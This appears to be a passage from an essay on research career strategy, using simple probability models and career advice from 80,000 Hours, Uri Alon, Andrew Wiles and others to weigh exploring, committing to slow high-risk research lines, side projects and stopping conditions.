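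If the student starts the slow line at once and works on it until she retires, she has a 22.1% chance of a breakthrough. She could instead spend the first t years exploring, by reading, doing short projects and questioning people who know the field, and then commit to the line that looks best. Exploring raises her chance of a breakthrough only if the line she ends up on has a probability p of being sound for which

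p × (1 − e^(−(40 − t)/30)) is more than 0.221.

After ten years of exploring, the bracketed term falls from 0.74 to 0.63, so p, the probability that the chosen line is sound, has to rise from 30% to about 35% for exploring to be worthwhile. The table shows the required p for different delays.

| Years spent exploring | Slow line (a breakthrough every 30 years on average) | Fast line (every 3 years) |
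|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 31% | 30% |
| 8 | 34% | 30% |
| 10 | 35% | 30% |
| 20 | 45% | 30% |
| 30 | 78% | 31% |

Exploring takes years from the end of the bet. On the fast line, losing those years barely affects her chance of success, because 99.9% of sound lines at that speed succeed within 20 years. On the slow line, 26% of sound lines still have no result after 40 years, so each year she gives up lowers her chance. These figures leave out any ordinary results she produces while exploring, which would make exploring easier to justify.

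A delay of a few years therefore does little harm, even on the slow line, provided that exploring improves her choice. Trying out the lines will not improve it. If she works on two slow lines for five years each and neither succeeds, she should give each a 27% chance of being sound, which is lower than the chance for a line she has never worked on.

A milestone like the one her supervisor proposed does better, because sound lines reach it within five years 80% of the time and unsound ones only 30%. Suppose she spends five years testing one line, stays if it reaches the milestone and otherwise moves to a fresh line. Even if those five years have no chance of producing the breakthrough, the line she ends up on has about a 40% chance of being sound. That is more than the 32% needed to make up for the five-year delay, and her chance of a breakthrough rises to about 28%.

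The calculation changes if the researcher also counts success after she retires. Suppose a younger colleague would continue her line of research for another 40 years and would not have worked on it otherwise. Ten years of exploring is then worthwhile if it raises the chance that the line is sound to 31%, because ten years is a small part of eighty. A researcher who can found a group that outlasts her can therefore reasonably explore for longer.

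Now suppose nobody recognises a breakthrough until 25 years after the work that produced it. If she cares only about success she sees before she retires, only her first 15 years of work can count. Her chance of success falls to 11.8%, and ten years of exploring would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance that the line is sound to 77%. If she doesn't mind when the recognition comes, the lag doesn't matter and the required chance is 35% again.

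### Advice that counts on quick news

*Career exploration*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want their careers to do good, suggests making exploration a top priority for 5% to 20% of a career, or two to eight years. It starts from the secretary problem, a puzzle in which an interviewer sees candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. To have the best chance of picking the top candidate, the interviewer should reject the first 37% and then take the next one who beats them all. 80,000 Hours recommends exploring for much less than 37% of a career, partly because the puzzle leaves out the downsides of looking. The interviewer in the puzzle can also rank each candidate immediately, which nobody can do with slow lines of research.

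The table supports a search of two to eight years. 80,000 Hours also estimates that finding a path twice as good would justify searching for up to half a career. That limit is cautious for the slow line, because doubling the chance that the line is sound would justify a search of 26 years.

The 80,000 Hours guide lists three conditions for a path worth trying: it might be much better than the present favourite, the person is unsure about it, and trying it would settle the doubt fairly easily. Without the third, it is "better just to take your best guess now", according to the guide. The slow line meets the first two conditions, but trying it would not easily settle the student's doubt. By this test, she should decide on the evidence she already has rather than join for a few years to see how it goes.

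The guide's preferred strategy is to pick the path that would be best if it went unusually well, stay if it is going well and otherwise switch. But after four years, 88% of sound slow lines would have shown no results, so a lack of results by then is weak evidence that a researcher should leave. Switching can still raise her chance of a breakthrough, as splitting a career between lines does, but only if she can enter each new line quickly.

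80,000 Hours advises people who are undecided about quitting to quit. It cites a study in which the economist Steven Levitt offered undecided people a coin toss, and 22,500 accepted. When Levitt followed up two and six months later, those who had made an important change were 2.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. The study only measured how people felt within half a year, so it can't tell a researcher whether to leave a line of work whose result might take thirty years.

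Another rule, from *How much career exploration is enough*, is to explore for as long as exploring keeps changing your mind. This works when evidence arrives steadily, because a settled opinion then means you have learned most of what there is to learn. On the slow line, a year without a result lowers the student's belief only from 30% to 29.3%, so her opinion would look settled after the first year even though she had seen almost no evidence.

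Some experienced researchers tell beginners to work like a start-up. They argue that most early ideas are bad, so a beginner should write down ten, ask someone senior to rank them, test a small version of the best, and change direction quickly if nobody is interested. Other people's interest gives the beginner quick feedback and serves as a proxy for the worth of the work.

Asking a senior person to rank ideas before starting takes weeks, even if the work would take decades. If the ideas' true worth follows a bell curve and the senior person's opinion correlates with it at only 0.3, the top-ranked of ten ideas will still average nearly half a standard deviation better than a typical one. The correlation may well be lower in a slow line of research, since senior people have seen few results to learn from.

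Critics of the start-up approach worry that after several years of it, a beginner may exchange a good question for a nearby one that already has experts, and learn to prefer it. Some suspect that physicists could have found the foundations of quantum computing much sooner if supervisors had not steered curious students away from the meaning of quantum mechanics. Defenders reply that most beginners' ideas fail because beginners don't know the existing work, which a few years of guided research would fix. Both sides have only examples and impressions as evidence.

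### Advice that allows for the lag

Other scientists advise saving long problems for later in a career. Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, compares problems by how feasible they are and how much new knowledge they would bring, and discards any problem that is worse than another on both measures. Among the rest, the best choice depends on career stage. A new graduate student needs an easy problem, because early success builds confidence. Postdoctoral researchers have little time, so they need problems that are both feasible and interesting. A new laboratory head, who is choosing a field for at least ten years, might take on a grand challenge that splits into many smaller projects.

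Employers judge people before slow work can produce anything, which can make it better to delay that work. Suppose the student's employers would dismiss anyone with nothing to show after ten years. If she starts the slow work at once, her chance of a breakthrough before they dismiss her is 8.5%. If she does ordinary work for ten years and wins a secure job, she has 30 years left and a 19% chance of a breakthrough. Waiting is better if her chance of winning the secure job is above about 45%.

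The advice also depends on her still wanting to pursue the slow line of research when she is free to choose it. She may not, since professors' work did not suddenly become more novel when they won tenure.

Coordinating with others depends less on getting news quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends that people with shared aims work out how best to divide themselves among the available opportunities, then each move towards filling the gaps. They should specialise more than they would alone. As a rough guess, it suggests that a community should devote 5% to 30% of its resources to gaining information, so a community of 3,000 would have 150 to 900 people exploring full time. Some members should also work on things that bring benefits soon and others on things that bring them late, because both have diminishing returns.

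Only the advice on exploring depends on getting results, and a community can wait longer for those results than one person can. 80,000 Hours adds that information is worth less if other members of the community don't act on it.

When researchers coordinate, each should ask who would give up least by taking the slow line, rather than whether they are good at it themselves. Suppose two students each plan to work for 40 years, one on the slow line and one on ordinary projects. The first would take 25 years on average to get a breakthrough if the line is sound, or could produce one ordinary result a year. The second would take 30 years on average, or could produce three ordinary results every five years. If a breakthrough is worth 200 ordinary results, the pair's combined work is worth 72 ordinary results with the first student on the slow line and 84 with the second. The second student should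 therefore take the slow line, although the first is better at it.

### Side projects

Once she has committed, the student can protect herself by keeping a main line of research and some quicker projects. The mathematician Andrew Wiles did something similar while trying to prove Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Three Rules for Tackling a World-Famous Math Problem*, he worked in near secrecy because people who knew about the project kept asking for progress reports. He gradually released research he had saved up so that people wouldn't notice a gap in his output.

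If quicker projects take a quarter of the student's time and keep her employed for 40 years, she can put 30 years' work into the slow line. Her chance of a breakthrough is 19%, compared with 8.5% if she works on the slow line full time and loses her job after ten years. On these numbers, the quicker projects would improve her chance as long as they took less than three quarters of her time.

If her bold project fails, a steady trickle of smaller papers from side projects may also help colleagues see that she was unlucky rather than idle. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) leaves this out of its model, in which each scientist attempts a single study. The paper suggests that failure may be less damaging if there are journals for null results and Registered Reports, in which a journal accepts a study based on its plan before anyone knows the outcome.

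The calculation assumes that an hour on the slow line of research is worth as much when fitted between other tasks as when the researcher works on nothing else. For some people it isn't. In *Andrew Wiles* (2016), an interview in the online mathematics magazine Plus, Wiles said that some mathematicians work on several things and switch when they get stuck, but that he can't think about anything else once he is stuck. Wiles is one famous success, so his case doesn't show how often side projects keep a slow line going.

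### Work and skills that survive failure

Wiles advised younger mathematicians to choose a problem with structure, meaning deep connections to other valuable ideas, so that they could still prove other things if they failed to solve it. He loved Fermat's last theorem as a child but thought it irresponsible to work on professionally until other researchers tied it to a central conjecture in number theory. When someone asked how to begin proving that there are infinitely many perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3), he advised against trying, because the question had gained no structure in two thousand years.

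Useful by-products reduce what the student gives up each year she works on the slow line. If they are worth half an ordinary result a year, the cutoff belief for the line falls from 15% to 7.5%, and she should stay for her whole career instead of leaving after 27 years. The breakthrough would also need to be worth only 50 ordinary results, instead of 100, to justify starting.

Skills that keep their value work differently, because they matter only if she leaves. On the slow line, being able to return to ordinary work adds less than two ordinary results to the expected value of the bet, since much of her career is over by the time she leaves. On the fast line, it adds about 19 ordinary results. The slow line's average understates how much this ability matters to the student herself, because 82 students in a hundred will leave that line with 13 years still to work.

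The evidence on whether skills transfer is mixed. The pivot penalty suggests that researchers do worse when they enter a new subject, and 80,000 Hours warns that people who leave academia after a doctorate find it hard to return. Training for flexibility also has a drawback. 80,000 Hours says its earlier advice to build flexible skills encouraged people to go into consulting and software engineering instead of becoming experts in urgent problems. Skills that build expertise and also transfer, such as statistics for a biologist, avoid most of this conflict.

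### Stopping conditions and outside reviewers

The usual argument for writing down stopping conditions in advance is that people who have spent years on something find reasons to continue. Drug developers divide a project at decision points called go/no-go gates. *Risk in CNS drug discovery*, an article on drugs for the central nervous system, recommends agreeing beforehand who will decide at each gate, which questions the team must have answered and what criteria it will use. The team then designs its studies to answer those questions. The article explains the reasoning for this practice but does not show that teams with gates choose better.

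The student could use the five-year milestone to decide whether to continue. If she stays after reaching it and leaves after missing it, starting the slow line is worth about 21 ordinary results more than never starting. If she misses it but persuades herself to stay until retirement, starting is worth 9.6 more. Most of the gain therefore depends on her leaving if she misses the milestone.

A ten-year deadline alone is more dangerous, because on the slow line it is worth less than never giving up. In laboratory experiments on exploration, people typically stopped too soon, so a written condition for quitting may need a minimum stay as well as a maximum. It should also record her estimates of the breakthrough rate, the value of success and the chance that the line is sound. Otherwise she could quietly revise them later to justify whatever she wanted to do.

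Conditions can also be too rigid if they count only progress towards the original target. Alon describes research as a path that usually leaves its planned route, passes through a period when nothing makes sense, and sometimes ends at a different and better problem. Such conditions would treat that path as a failure.

Outside reviewers can help because they have no years of their own work on the project to justify. The bioengineer Michael Fischbach, in Stanford Engineering's *How to pick*, recommends spending months choosing a problem and discussing it with others, who may spot pitfalls the chooser missed. He also advises updating the plan regularly, since the original was made with less information. Alon's laboratory has a similar rule that nobody commits to a problem in the first three months. On the slow line, waiting three months is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a sound choice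 from 30% to 30.1%. Fischbach reports that his students value the slower process, but neither he nor Alon compares people who chose slowly with people who chose quickly.

Reviewers are less useful later if they treat a lack of results as failure. A reviewer who told the student to stop after ten years without a result would be 17 years early. She could ask reviewers narrower questions, such as whether she has met the condition she wrote down, or whether a newcomer with her skills and equipment should take up the line today. The answer to the second question doesn't depend on the time and money she has already spent.

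### Salary and the job market

A researcher who only wants to do as much good as possible may be neutral about scientific risk, but she still needs an income. Gross and Bergstrom model scientists who don't mind scientific risk for its own sake but dislike risk to their livelihoods. In their numerical example, science advances fastest when half of all projects produce nothing publishable. When scientists set their own rewards, they choose safer projects and work less hard, and science produces 19% less. They are still better off than under the rewards that would make science advance fastest, because those would leave too many of them with nothing.

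The student can look for positions that offer something close to a fixed salary, such as a long fellowship or a teaching job that doesn't depend on publications. Without one, she can follow her plan to stay for up to 27 years only if her funding lasts. 80,000 Hours similarly recommends long shots only to people who have a backup plan and whose losses would be limited.

A poor job market weakens the case for caution because there is less to lose. Whether it makes gambling sensible, as one student told Bergstrom it does, depends on how quickly the gamble can pay off. Suppose a breakthrough within ten years would guarantee a student a permanent job, and her chance of a breakthrough in that time is 8.5% on the slow line and 29% on the fast line. If steady work gives her a 20% chance of a job, the fast line improves her odds and the slow line more than halves them. If steady work gives her only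 a 5% chance, even the slow line improves her odds.
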